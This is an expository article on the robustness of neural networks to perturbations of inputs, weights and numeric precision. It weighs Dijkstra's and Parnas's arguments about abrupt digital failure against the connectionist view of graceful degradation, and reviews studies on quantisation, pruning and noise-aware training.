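# Robustness of neural networks to small changes in inputs, weights and arithmetic on digital hardware

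## What counts as a small change and a sudden failure

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. It passes an input, such as an image or a piece of text, through a series of layers that multiply, add and apply simple nonlinear functions, and returns a score for each possible answer. Training sets the weights, which then determine the function the network computes. A large language model has billions of weights. A computer stores each weight and each intermediate result as a pattern of bits.

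Inputs vary, memory chips occasionally flip a bit, and processors round numbers, so it matters whether such small changes alter a network's behaviour a little or a lot, and whether the network fails gradually or suddenly as the changes grow. The computer scientists Edsger Dijkstra and David Parnas argued that digital systems fail abruptly, because changing one bit can completely change what a program does. Many neural network researchers have expected networks to fail gradually, since a network spreads what it has learned over many weights and can lose a few of them with little effect. Others point to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make the network give a wrong output, and conclude that networks tolerate random changes but not deliberately chosen ones. The dispute is partly about facts and partly about what "small" and "sudden" mean.

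### Where a change enters, and how large it is

A network computes f(x; w), where x is the input and w the weights. A perturbation is a change of some stated size. It can change x, as when a camera adds noise to a picture, or w, as when stored bits flip or an engineer rounds the weights to save memory. It can also occur in the arithmetic while x and w stay the same. Computers round after every addition, so (a + b) + c can differ in its last digits from a + (b + c). Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, point out that two programs that add the same numbers in different orders get slightly different outputs from the same weights.

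A changed weight or a rounding error in an early layer reaches the later layers as a changed input. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) explains that a network's sensitivity to the weights of its first part therefore depends on how sensitive the second part is to its input.

Two common measures of a change's size are the largest change to any single number and the Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Brightening every pixel of a 10,000-pixel image by 0.01 gives a largest change of 0.01 and a Euclidean length of 1. Brightening only one pixel by 1 gives the same Euclidean length, but the largest change is 100 times greater. A claim that a network is robust to "small" changes therefore means little unless the measure is specified.

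Sensitivity is the size of the output change divided by the size of the input change. The Lipschitz constant is the upper limit on that ratio, the smallest number K for which

‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ K · ‖x₁ − x₂‖

holds for every pair of inputs. The same definition works for weights if one holds the input still. For a single matrix multiplication, with Euclidean length as the measure, K is the most that the matrix can stretch any vector. For a chain of layers one can multiply the layers' constants together, so ten layers that each stretch by at most 2 have a joint bound of 1,024. The true constant may be far lower, because the direction that one layer stretches most need not be the direction that the next layer stretches most.

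*Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) notes that finding the true Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient general method. It adds that standard self-attention has no finite constant over all possible inputs. Self-attention is the operation that a transformer, the design behind current language models, uses to relate each part of a text to the others. The constant is finite if the inputs stay within a fixed radius, and *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) cites a bound for that case that grows with the square root of the text's length.

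The available bounds can be very loose. Newhouse and colleagues trained a transformer with 145 million weights while holding its bound below 10, and it correctly predicted 21% of the tokens (words or word pieces) in internet text. To match the 39.4% of an ordinary model, they had to let the bound rise to 10^264. Yet the largest internal value in that network, over a batch of 393,000 tokens, was 160, so the bound is not a useful guide to how such a network behaves in practice. Tight bounds are more informative. The same team compared two small image classifiers, both about 45% accurate, with bounds of 15.2 and 7,619. As adversarial changes grew, the average probability given to the right class fell slowly for the network with the tighter bound and sharply for the other.

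A Lipschitz constant describes the worst case, which can be very far from the typical one. The simplest network, for example, is a classifier that computes w·x + b and chooses between two classes by the sign of the result. Only movement along w changes that result. An attacker who moves the input straight along w towards the boundary crosses it after some distance r. A random direction in d dimensions has a component of only about 1/√d along w, so a random change has to be roughly √d times as long as r to have the same effect. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, d is 150,528, so the random change has to be roughly 388 times as long.

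Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that the √d rule also holds for nonlinear classifiers if the boundary between classes is not too curved, and found that it worked well for the deep image classifiers of the time. The rule gives only an order of magnitude. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) considered a linear classifier with 2,500 inputs, for which √d is 50, and found that it tolerated at least 15 times as much random noise as adversarial noise. Fawzi and colleagues also studied a mixed case, in which m directions are drawn at random and the attacker can use any combination of them, and there the factor becomes √(d/m). An attacker who controls a randomly drawn 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a change only ten times the worst-case size, which in an image may still be too faint to see.

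### How a computer stores the numbers

The size of a rounding error, or of the change caused by a flipped bit, depends on the storage format. A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent and a fraction, and for ordinary values it represents ±1.fraction × 2^exponent. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) describes the trade-off between exponent bits, which increase range, and fraction bits, which increase precision within that range. FP32 uses 32 bits. BF16, introduced by Google, and FP16 each use 16 bits but divide them differently. Every format has one sign bit, in addition to the figures below, which follow *Half-precision inference of AI weather prediction models* (2026).

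| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest value | Largest relative rounding error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | about 3 × 10^38 | about 0.000006% |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | about 0.05% |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | about 3 × 10^38 | about 0.4% |

FP16 is eight times as precise as BF16 but turns anything above 65,504 into infinity. Both properties can matter in a single application. The weather study ran whole forecasting networks in 16 bits with negligible loss of skill, so long as the state of the atmosphere that passes from one forecast step to the next stayed in FP32. Rounding that state to 16 bits at every step caused overflow in FP16 and a substantial loss of skill in BF16. (Air pressure at sea level, about 101,000 pascals, is already too large for FP16.)

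The size of the change caused by a bit flip depends on which bit flips. If the weight 0.5 is stored in BF16, flipping the last fraction bit changes it to about 0.504, while flipping the top exponent bit changes it to about 1.7 × 10^38. Only the first change is small in the sense of the previous section.

Quantisation stores numbers in fewer bits, often as integers with a scale factor. INT8 uses eight bits per number and INT4 uses four. *Mixed-Precision Quantization for Language Models* (2025) gives the main attraction: GPT-3, a language model from 2020, takes 350 gigabytes in FP16 and about 90 in INT4. Usually a block of neighbouring weights shares one scale factor, 16 to 128 of them according to *Heterogeneity-Aware Microscaling for Efficient Low-Bit LLM Inference* (2026). In the version of INT4 that this paper describes, one bit holds the sign and three hold a magnitude from 0 to 7, which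 gives an evenly spaced grid. (FP4, a four-bit floating-point format, has a grid that is denser near zero.)

Suppose a block of weights is stored as integers from −7 to 7 with a shared scale factor. If the largest weight is 0.7, the scale factor can be 0.1, and a weight of 0.23 becomes the integer 2, which stands for 0.2. If the block also contains a single weight of 7, the scale factor has to be 1, and 0.23 becomes 0. Rounding error in an integer format therefore depends on the largest number in the block, whereas in floating point it is proportional to the number itself. Integers do have an advantage against bit flips, however, because a flip in a stored integer can change a weight by at most 14 steps, from −7 to 7. A flip in the scale factor still alters the whole block.

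### From smooth scores to a single choice

A network's logits are the scores it gives to its possible outputs. A classifier returns the class with the highest logit. A language model has a logit for every token in its vocabulary. Under greedy decoding, it appends the token with the highest logit to the text and repeats. The margin is the gap between the highest and second-highest logits.

Greedy decoding picks the token with the highest logit, so the output can stay the same while the logits drift, then change abruptly when another token's logit becomes the highest. Suppose that a perturbation moves every logit by at most δ. The highest logit can fall by δ and the second highest can rise by δ, so the gap between them, called the margin, shrinks by at most 2δ. Wu and Xu state this as a lemma that the greedy token cannot change while the largest logit change is below half the margin.

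The step comes from how the program chooses a token, not from the network. If the program instead draws the next token at random, using probabilities computed from the logits, those probabilities change smoothly. Wu and Xu prove that, at the standard setting, the probability of any set of tokens shifts by at most half the largest change in any logit. In their measurements on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about seven billion weights, moving from FP32 to BF16 shifted these probabilities by about one percentage point on average.

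Small changes alter the output more often when more of the margins are thin. *Vega-Fafnir* (2026), a study of rounding noise in greedy decoding, measured the margin at 18,689 positions in generated text and found a median of 3.12, with 8.1% of positions at 0.25 or less. No output in that study changed at a margin above 0.375. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, compared BF16 with FP16 on a small model and found an even sharper separation between the margins where outputs changed and those where they didn't. The two outputs diverged on 59 of 100 prompts, and in 30 of those 59 the top two tokens were exactly tied where the outputs diverged. On comparable prompts where the formats agreed, the median margin was about 5.9.

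Failures that are sudden for individual inputs look gradual when averaged over many. Wu and Xu looked at the first token of the answer to each of 500 questions and ran the model with progressively coarser arithmetic. FP16 moved the most affected logit by 0.033 on average and changed 3 of the 500 tokens. BF16 moved it by 0.26 and changed 9. Rounding the weights to an 8-bit floating-point format moved it by 0.97 and changed 22, and a version of BF16 that rounds more often inside the attention layers moved it by 2.07 and changed 37. The count rises gradually because the questions have different margins, so their tokens change at different sizes of error.

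### Why the measure of performance matters

The same damage can look gradual on one measure and catastrophic on another. Suppose that a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, and that an answer of 1,000 tokens counts only if every token is right. The answer then succeeds with probability p^1000. If p falls from 0.9999 to 0.999, the chance of success falls from about 0.90 to 0.37. If p falls to 0.99, still less than one percentage point below where it started, the chance is 0.00004, or about one in 23,000.

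This calculation has been used before in the study of "emergent abilities", skills that seem to appear suddenly once language models reach a certain size. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the suddenness came from the scoring. If the accuracy per token, p, improves smoothly as models grow, the number of wrong tokens in an answer of L tokens, roughly L(1 − p), falls smoothly too, but exact-match accuracy behaves like p^L and rises sharply only late.

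Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on the GPT-3 family with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Exact-match accuracy rose sharply with model size, while token edit distance, which counts how many tokens must change to correct the answer, improved steadily on the same outputs. Testing on more questions revealed that even the small models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, two all-or-nothing scoring rules accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. The same arithmetic applies to a model that gets worse with damage, so its all-or-nothing score can drop suddenly even if the model degrades steadily.

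The assumption of independence is false, as they concede in a footnote, and it can make the estimate too high or too low. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats the power formula only as a baseline. At p = 0.99 the chance of a flawless run drops below one half at 69 steps, but a system that can recover from an error may still succeed, and dependence between errors can push the true figure well above or below the formula's. Arbuzov, Dong and Bei (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that the formula is too pessimistic for text, because only about 5 to 10% of tokens really depend on distant context. If errors fell on those tokens alone, a 1,000-token answer would have 50 to 100 tokens that could be wrong, and at p = 0.99 its chance of containing no errors would be between 0.37 and 0.61 instead of 0.00004. Even then, accuracy on whole answers would fall much faster than accuracy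 per token.

Two papers give reasons to doubt the stronger claim that sudden jumps are only a product of scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on two multiple-choice exams over the course of training. It scored them by the probability they gave to the right answer and by the Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities. Both measures are continuous, but both still showed a threshold. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, object to token edit distance as a measure of arithmetic ability. A model that answers 2724 when the correct sum is 9724 is one token off but wrong by 7,000, so a smooth curve on this measure need not mean smooth progress at arithmetic.

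Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, take a position between the two camps. They reset the last layers of a small language model to 80 different random starting points and retrained each copy on the same mixture of news and exam questions. The copies fell into two clusters, one scoring near zero on the exam and the other at or above chance, and the clusters remained when the team used a continuous measure of loss. In small models trained on addition, the share of successful runs mostly rose smoothly with size, even though the most common result jumped. With only one run per size, chance would have determined whether performance appeared to jump or rise gradually.

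Berti and colleagues describe contrary evidence from Sun and Wang, who re-analysed several thousand public models on twelve benchmarks, none of which showed a sharp transition. But pooling many models can hide jumps that happen at different sizes, just as pooling 500 questions hides 500 separate steps. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not others, which seems right. A collapse in exact-match accuracy is weak evidence that anything inside the network failed suddenly, and a collapse that also appears on a continuous measure is much better evidence. The all-or-nothing score is still reasonable when someone needs the whole answer to be right, as with a working program or a correct sum.

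### Gradual and abrupt

A network degrades gracefully when its performance falls in small steps as damage grows in small steps. It fails abruptly when a small increase in damage drops its performance most of the way to chance, the score of pure guessing. These terms have a definite meaning only once one specifies how performance is measured and the scales on which performance and damage are plotted.

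Pruning, which deletes weights from a trained network, shows how the choice of axis for damage can affect whether a failure looks sudden. *Breaking the Compression Barrier* (2026) found that VGG16, an image classifier, fell off a "performance cliff" at about 98% of weights removed, or about 90% when the method deletes whole units instead of single weights. *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks Pruning* (2026), in which the network is retrained after each cut, likewise reports little loss up to 98% and then a sharp transition. On an axis from 0 to 100% removed, the range from 98% to 99.9% fits into the last fiftieth, so any decline there looks sudden. But over that range the network shrinks twentyfold, from 2% of its weights to 0.1%, and the decline might look gradual on a logarithmic axis of weights remaining.

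Measuring performance alone can also mislead, since a quantity inside the network may decline steadily while behaviour stays the same. *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* (2026) tracked how much of the internal structure specific to a given capability survived as pruning continued. That share shrank smoothly from the first cuts, before the model's error changed, and behaviour collapsed once the share fell below a critical value. The evidence covers only three models, and the paper describes it as preliminary. The pattern resembles that of the margin, which can shrink without changing the output until it reaches zero. Under greedy decoding, every failure on a single input is abrupt in this way, so the question of whether failure is gradual or abrupt is only meaningful for a set of inputs. The answer then depends on whether the inputs' margins run out at different amounts of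 damage or at about the same amount.

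## The argument that digital systems fail abruptly

Parnas and Dijkstra argued in the 1980s that ordinary programs fail abruptly. Parnas focused mainly on how a program responds to its inputs, and Dijkstra on the bits that hold the program and its data, so their arguments apply to a neural network in different ways.

### Parnas on continuity and testing

In June 1985 Parnas resigned from a panel advising the US government on the computing for a planned missile shield, the Strategic Defense Initiative. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) explained why he thought nobody could make the shield's software trustworthy. He began with analog systems, which engineers can describe with continuous functions. He wrote that such a system can contain "no hidden surprises" because a small change in its input always causes a correspondingly small change in its output. An engineer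 can calculate how it will behave, test that its parts stay within their normal range, and rely on the result.

A digital system has separate states, so there is no assurance that a small change in its input will cause only a small change in its output. Before computers, digital systems had so few states that engineers could test all of them. Computer hardware has far more, but it consists largely of many copies of small circuits, and engineers can test each kind of circuit exhaustively. Software has a vast number of states, little repetition and no continuity. A program that handles inputs of 99 and 101 correctly may fail at 100, so testing nearby inputs gives little evidence that it works. Parnas thought better technology would not remove this difference.

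The most basic source of such jumps is the conditional branch, "if B, do this, otherwise do that", since a tiny change in the input can switch B from true to false. In *Continuity and Robustness of Programs*, Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman (2012) replied to Parnas that many programs with branches are still continuous. A branch causes no jump if both sides give the same result at the point where the program switches between them. The absolute value of x, for example, is x on one side of zero and −x on the other, and both are 0 at zero. Sorting is also continuous, with a Lipschitz constant of 1, because if no number in a list changes by more than some amount, no entry in the sorted list changes by more than that amount. Their partly automatic checker verified continuity for 11 of 13 algorithms, though they concede that complete software systems are rarely continuous.

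The layers of a neural network are usually continuous functions. For example, ReLU, a common nonlinear function, returns x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, so its output does not jump at zero. A network with 1,000 ReLU units can have up to 2^1000 patterns of units switched on and off, which is too many to test exhaustively, but its scores do not jump when one pattern changes to another.

The abrupt change happens when the program picks the token with the highest logit. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe a similar difference between two outputs of programs that find the shortest route through a network of N roads. If no road's length changes by more than 1 km, the length of the shortest route changes by at most N km, but the route itself can switch to entirely different roads. The logits are like the route's length, and the chosen token is like the route.

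Continuity also guarantees less than Parnas supposed. Chaudhuri and colleagues point out that e^x is continuous but still hugely amplifies errors. At x = 20, adding 0.01 to x raises the result by about 4.9 million. In a debate that Denning (1989) published as *Teaching Computing Science*, Parnas later wrote that older technologies can be just as sensitive. Near resonance, a slight change in frequency can make a structure collapse or a component burn out. For a network, it is therefore more useful to ask how steep the function is, but the Lipschitz bounds that researchers can compute for large networks are mostly too loose to answer this. Parnas's argument is a good reason not to trust a few tests, but it doesn't establish that networks fail abruptly.

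### Dijkstra's proof that some bits are heavy

Dijkstra (1988), in *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science*, called the computer the first large-scale digital device. With familiar tools, pressing a pencil slightly harder makes a slightly thicker line, and someone who has tried a hammer on the smallest and largest nails can trust it with the sizes in between. But he wrote that changing a single bit in a program can have "the most drastic consequences". He added that there would never be a meaningful measure of distance under which small changes have small effects.

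A correspondent challenged that last claim, and Dijkstra (1992), in *Why "heavy-weight" bits are unavoidable*, answered with a proof of a few lines:

1. A store has n bits, and the smallest possible change is to flip one of them.
2. Each pattern of bits stands for a value, and d(x, y) is the distance between two values. It obeys the triangle inequality, d(x, y) ≤ d(x, z) + d(z, y), which means that a detour through z is never shorter than the direct way.
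3. Suppose that small changes have small effects, so that each flip moves the value by at most 1.
4. At most n flips turn any pattern into any other, so no two values can be more than n apart.
5. But n bits can hold any whole number from 0 to 2^n − 1, so a store that satisfies step 3 wastes nearly all its capacity.

When n = 8, the bits in ordinary binary are worth 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128, so they can represent the numbers from 0 to 255. Flipping the top bit changes the value by 128. A counting code avoids such heavy bits by using the number of 1s in the store as the value. Every flip then changes the value by exactly 1, but eight bits can represent only the numbers from 0 to 8, and reaching 255 takes 255 bits. Dijkstra explained that by "never" he had meant for as long as people refuse to accept this exponential increase in bits.

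Assigning the bit patterns to numbers in a different order doesn't prevent a single flip from causing a large change. In the standard eight-bit Gray code, a single flip can cross the whole range, because 0 is written as 00000000 and 255 as 10000000. This is possible even though neighbouring numbers in a Gray code always differ in one bit, which resembles the property that Dijkstra ruled out. In any encoding, if n flips are enough to get from one end of the range to the other, at least one of them must change the value by at least 1/n of the range. With eight bits, some flip must change the value by at least 32.

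### From one number to a whole network

The last step of the proof depends on the stored value being a single number. Dijkstra's only condition on a "meaningful" distance is the triangle inequality, and the number of bits in which two patterns differ satisfies it. By that measure, every bit flip has size 1, and all 2^n patterns lie within n of each other. Dijkstra might have replied that a count of differing bits is useless for measuring effects. That is true if the bits encode one integer, but less clearly true if they encode a long list of separate weights.

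A unit with 1,000 weights can store each one in a single bit, as −1 or +1. This code is as efficient as possible, because each of the 2^1000 bit patterns gives a different set of weights, yet no bit has a higher place value than another. If the inputs are also −1 or +1, the weighted sum ranges from −1,000 to 1,000, and flipping any one weight changes it by exactly 2. For a given input, the sum depends only on how many weights match their inputs, so it is effectively a counting code.

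The 1/n minimum in Dijkstra's proof is large for a single weight but tiny for a large network. A BF16 weight has 16 bits, so some single-bit flip must change its value by at least a sixteenth of its range. To apply the minimum to a whole network, let the distance between two networks be the share of inputs on which they give different answers, which obeys the triangle inequality. Seven billion BF16 weights contain 112 billion bits. Even if two settings of those weights disagreed on every input, the proof would guarantee only that some flip on the way from one setting to the other changes the answer on at least one input in 112 billion.

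The proof also concerns stored values, and the rest of the network can shrink or magnify a change in a value before it reaches the output. A damaged weight has no effect when the input multiplies it by zero, while a slight change to a weight can alter the output when the margin is small. William Scherlis, a computer scientist who took part in Denning's debate, accepted that conventional software is discontinuous in principle but argued that designers of large systems deliberately seek a "coarse continuity", in which a modest amount of work brings a modest improvement. He was writing about deliberate revisions, not accidental damage, but a network's behaviour could likewise be smooth even if its individual weights are not.

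(The instructions that carry out the network's arithmetic are ordinary software, and Dijkstra's warning applies to them in full. They usually take up much less memory than the weights, which fill 14 gigabytes in this example, so a random flip is more likely to hit a weight.)

### Spare capacity and error correction

Dijkstra assumed that people want to use their bits efficiently, but a trained network may hold far more bits than its behaviour requires. Some of this surplus exists because different arrangements of the weights can give exactly the same function. For example, reordering the 1,000 units of a layer, together with their connections, leaves the function unchanged, and specifying the order takes about 8,500 bits. This is a tiny part of the layer's storage, since with 1,000 inputs and 16-bit weights its incoming weights occupy 16 million bits. The pruning of VGG16 suggests that the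 surplus is much larger if the network only has to behave roughly the same.

Spare capacity makes tolerance possible but doesn't guarantee it. Suppose a 16-bit store holds only the numbers from 0 to 8. A counting code, which represents a number by how many bits are set to 1, needs eight bits, and flipping any one bit changes the value by at most 1. Ordinary binary needs only four bits, but flipping the highest of them turns 0 into 8, even though the other twelve bits are idle. Whether a network is more like the counting code or the binary one depends on how training uses the spare capacity, which the proof cannot show. Pruning results don't show it either, because the engineer chooses which weights to remove and often retrains the rest.

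Error-correcting codes deliberately add extra bits so that errors can be repaired. The simplest code stores each bit three times and takes a majority vote, which corrects any single flip. Richard Hamming invented codes that need far fewer extra bits. Seven check bits are enough to repair any single flip in a 64-bit word. They must produce a different pattern for each of the 71 bits that could flip, and one more for "no error". That makes 72 patterns, which is more than the 64 that six bits allow but fewer than the 128 that seven allow.

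An overhead of 11% is far below the exponential overhead in Dijkstra's proof, but it does not refute his argument. In his 1988 talk, Dijkstra remarked in brackets that redundancy and error correction do not essentially change the picture. He gave no reason, but a good one is that the code corrects the first flip in a word without reducing how much each bit contributes to the stored number. A second flip in the same word exceeds what the code can repair, and the number may then be wrong by any amount.

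Error correction of this kind makes failures rarer, but it also makes the failure rate rise more steeply with the bit error rate. If bits flip independently at a rate of one in a million, about 1 unprotected 64-bit word in 16,000 contains a flip, while about 1 protected word in 400 million contains two or more. At a rate of one in a thousand, the figures are about 1 in 16 and 1 in 400. This thousandfold rise in the bit error rate multiplies failures by about a thousand without the code and by about a million with it.

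The assumption of independence matters. In another part of his case against the missile shield, Parnas wrote that he had seen "fail-soft" software succeed only where past experience could predict the likely failures, component failures were rare and independent, the system had spare capacity, and missing a deadline did no lasting harm. Errors are not independent when an attacker chooses which bits to flip or when a faulty chip repeats the same error.

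Hamming took part in Denning's debate and objected, without mentioning his codes, that ordinary language is just as vulnerable to a single error. This is a fair point against Dijkstra's claim that computers are a radical novelty, but it is not evidence that computers are robust.

### What the argument predicts for networks

The best reply on Dijkstra's behalf is that however widely a network spreads what it has learned, the computer still stores each weight in a compact code where some bits matter far more than others. One bit in every 16 of a BF16 model is a top exponent bit, and flipping it can make an ordinary weight enormous. Spreading a skill over a thousand weights gives little protection if a single flip can make one of them far larger than all the others combined.

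Storing BF16 weights in a counting code would be impractical, because each weight would need 65,535 bits and the 14-gigabyte model would grow to about 57 terabytes. Coarser weights need far fewer bits. INT4 weights that run from −7 to 7 have 15 levels, which a counting code can hold in 14 bits. A network that works in INT4 could therefore avoid heavy bits in its weights and still take up slightly less space than its BF16 version, not counting the shared scale factors, which would need their own protection. This means that heavy bits result from how people choose to store networks.

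If Dijkstra's argument applies to networks as people store them now, the damage from bit flips should depend much more on which bits flip than on how many. Some single flips should ruin a network that tolerates thousands of others. As flips accumulate, each copy of the network should work almost normally until one hits a critical bit, and then fail at once.

Averaging accuracy over many copies of a network could hide abrupt failures in individual copies. Suppose a network has a million critical bits, and flipping any one of them ruins it. At a bit error rate of 7 in 10 million, about half of all copies fail. At a tenth of that rate about 7% fail, and at ten times that rate 99.9% do. Average accuracy would decline smoothly over this hundredfold range of error rates, even though each copy that failed did so abruptly. Experimenters therefore have to report the spread between copies as well as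 the average.

One ruinous flip is enough to confirm Dijkstra's claim that a single bit *can* have drastic consequences, however many other flips are harmless. The stronger claim, that networks typically fail abruptly, is easier to test. It would be undermined if experimenters flipped bits at random, including top exponent bits, and found that individual copies of a network got worse in small steps on a continuous measure such as perplexity. Tolerance of slight noise on every weight would be much weaker evidence against it, because such noise includes none of the enormous changes that flipping a top exponent bit can cause.

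A further experiment would test whether heavy bits cause the abrupt failure. One could store the same INT4 network once in ordinary binary and once in a counting code, which has no heavy bits, then protect the scale factors in both and flip the same number of weight bits in each. If the counting-code version degraded gradually and the binary version collapsed, Dijkstra would be right about the cause. If both collapsed equally suddenly, the cause would have to be the function the network computes, not how it is stored.

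## The argument that neural networks degrade gracefully

People who expect neural networks to fail gradually reason from how a network stores what it has learned, whereas Dijkstra reasoned from how a computer stores each number. If a skill depends on thousands of weights, and each weight contributes a little to many skills, then losing a few weights should weaken many skills slightly without destroying any.

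### The connectionists of the 1980s

In the 1980s a group of psychologists and computer scientists, including David Rumelhart, James McClelland and Geoffrey Hinton, proposed neural networks as models of the human mind. They became known as connectionists because their models store knowledge in the weights, which are the strengths of the connections between simple units. *Parallel Distributed Processing*, a textbook chapter on the approach, lists graceful degradation among the basic properties of such networks. It also lists the fact that the whole pattern of activity, rather than any single part, produces the network's behaviour.

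One of the connectionists' smallest models links the sight of an object to its smell. It has four input units, four output units and 16 weights. A rose is represented by a value of +1 or −1 on each unit, and each weight is a quarter of the product of the values of the two units it connects. Each output is then the sum of four contributions of size 0.25, all with the correct sign. If one input unit outputs 0 instead, every output shrinks from 1 to 0.75 in size but keeps its sign. Cutting one connection shrinks a single output by the same amount. In both cases the signs stay correct without any mechanism for detecting or repairing errors.

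The same 16 weights can also store a second pair, the sight and smell of a steak, if the two sets of weights are added together. The two memories do not interfere with each other as long as the model is intact and the two sights are uncorrelated. But storing both makes the model less tolerant of damage. Silencing two inputs halves all four outputs if the model stores only the rose, whereas it can reduce two of them to zero if the model stores both. Spreading knowledge over many weights therefore protects it only while the network has spare capacity.

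Another of their models retrieved a person's name from a description of his age, occupation and other traits. Wrong details did no serious harm as long as the description still fitted the right person best, but once it fitted someone else better, the model returned the wrong name. So even in the early examples, degradation was abrupt when the model had to choose one answer.

### Why independent errors mostly cancel

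The mathematical reason to expect tolerance is that a unit in a network adds up many terms. Suppose it adds n terms that each contribute c, so that the sum is nc. Now give each term an independent error with an average of zero and a typical size of e. Some errors are positive and some negative, and their sum has a typical size of only e√n. The relative error of the whole sum is therefore

e√n / nc = (e/c) / √n.

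With 10,000 terms, the sum is typically off by only 1% even if each error is as large as the term it affects.

This calculation assumes that the terms have the same sign. If they have mixed signs and largely cancel, the correct sum also grows only as √n, and the relative error stays near e/c however many terms there are. The calculation also assumes that the errors are independent. If an attacker gives all of them the same harmful sign, they add up to en, which is 100 times the typical random error when n is 10,000. Finally, it assumes that no single error is as large as the whole sum, so it does not apply to a flipped top exponent bit.

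In *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026) rely on the same averaging when they model errors in analogue hardware. They argue that the sum of the errors is close to a normal distribution, whatever the distribution of the individual errors, and that engineers can cancel a shared bias by shifting the weights. That seems reasonable for a device whose errors are limited in size.

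Averaging within a layer also doesn't protect all layers equally, because an error in an early layer passes through all the later ones. *On the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) reports that removing units and connections from a trained image classifier, or altering its weights, did considerably more harm when the changes were in early layers than in later ones.

### Spare weights and flat regions

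In *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990), Le Cun, Denker and Solla put the idea of spare capacity to practical use. They reported that one could delete half or more of the weights in a reasonable network and end up with one that worked just as well or better. They tested the method on a network that recognised handwritten digits.

The method has to decide which weights to delete. Let L be the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Near the end of training the slope of L is close to zero, so a small change δ to the weights raises the loss by about

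ΔL ≈ ½ Σᵢⱼ hᵢⱼ δᵢ δⱼ,

where the h's are second derivatives, which measure how sharply the loss curves. Deleting weight i means changing it by −wᵢ. If one ignores interactions between weights, the cost is ½ hᵢᵢ wᵢ², and the method deletes the weights for which this is smallest. A large weight can be dispensable if the loss is flat in its direction, and a small one can matter if the loss curves steeply.

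In *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, Hassibi and Stork (1992) accounted for interactions between weights and claimed that both *Optimal Brain Damage* and the simpler rule of deleting the smallest weights often remove the wrong ones. Pruning depends on a careful choice of weights, so its success is weak evidence that a network would survive losing the same number of weights at random.

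The formula is more useful for random noise. If every weight receives independent noise of typical size σ, the interactions cancel on average and the expected rise in loss is ½σ² Σ hᵢᵢ. With d weights, the noise has a Euclidean length of about σ√d. A worst-case change of that length raises the loss by ½σ² d·λ, where λ is the curvature in the steepest direction. The worst-case rise is therefore larger than the random one by a factor of λ divided by the average curvature. A network with a billion weights can have a few extremely steep directions and still be almost flat on average, because those few barely affect the average.

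A flat minimum is a low-loss solution with little curvature around it. According to Jacobson and colleagues, researchers have been interested in flat minima mainly because of a theory that they perform better on unseen data. Flat minima also tolerate noise in the weights, since by definition nearby weights give a similar loss.

Training can favour such regions. Random weight perturbation adds fresh noise to the weights at every step and computes the update from the noisy copy. This minimises the average loss in a neighbourhood of the weights, which by the formula above is roughly the ordinary loss plus a penalty on curvature. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) instead shifts the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss fastest and computes the update from the shifted weights.

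### How much noise training can buy

Jacobson and colleagues compared these methods on ResNet-18, an image classifier, using CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They added random noise to every weight, scaling the noise to the largest weight in the same filter (a group of weights that detects one feature). The table gives the percentage of test images the network classified correctly. Guessing would score 1%.

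| Training method | No noise | Noise 0.02 | Noise 0.03 | Noise 0.05 | Noise 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.3 | 77.2 | 72.0 | 56.2 | 47.1 |
| SAM, moderate step | 80.3 | 79.1 | 76.8 | 66.5 | 52.9 |
| Random noise of 0.05 | 78.7 | 77.7 | 76.3 | 70.4 | 56.6 |
| Random noise of 0.08 | 77.1 | 76.2 | 75.2 | 71.0 | 61.4 |

The ordinary network already declines gradually over this range. At noise 0.07, individual copies had got worse by similar amounts, with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points across different draws of the noise. The standard deviation would have been about 38 points if the average had come from a mixture of working copies that scored 79% and ruined copies that scored 1%. This is good evidence that the function the network computes can degrade gracefully, but it does not address Dijkstra's point about heavy bits.

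Engineers usually train with the noise they expect in service. Jacobson and colleagues found that slightly stronger noise works better, though the gain was negligible at a test noise of 0.02. To explain this, they give an upper limit on the loss on new data, which is the training loss under stronger noise plus a penalty that shrinks as the training noise grows. Some extra noise can therefore lower the limit. Too much noise early on stalls training, especially with SAM. Raising the noise gradually from zero increased accuracy at a test noise of 0.07 from 61.4% to 65.3%.

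They also simulated two kinds of analogue memory. Analogue in-memory computing stores each weight as the electrical conductance of a tiny device, and the currents through many devices add up to the weighted sum. This saves the energy of moving weights to a processor, but the conductances are never exact. On SONOS flash memory, which has small errors, the ordinary network lost no accuracy. On resistive memory, which has errors about ten times as large, its accuracy fell from 79.3% to 65.6%, while the best version trained with noise reached 74.3%.

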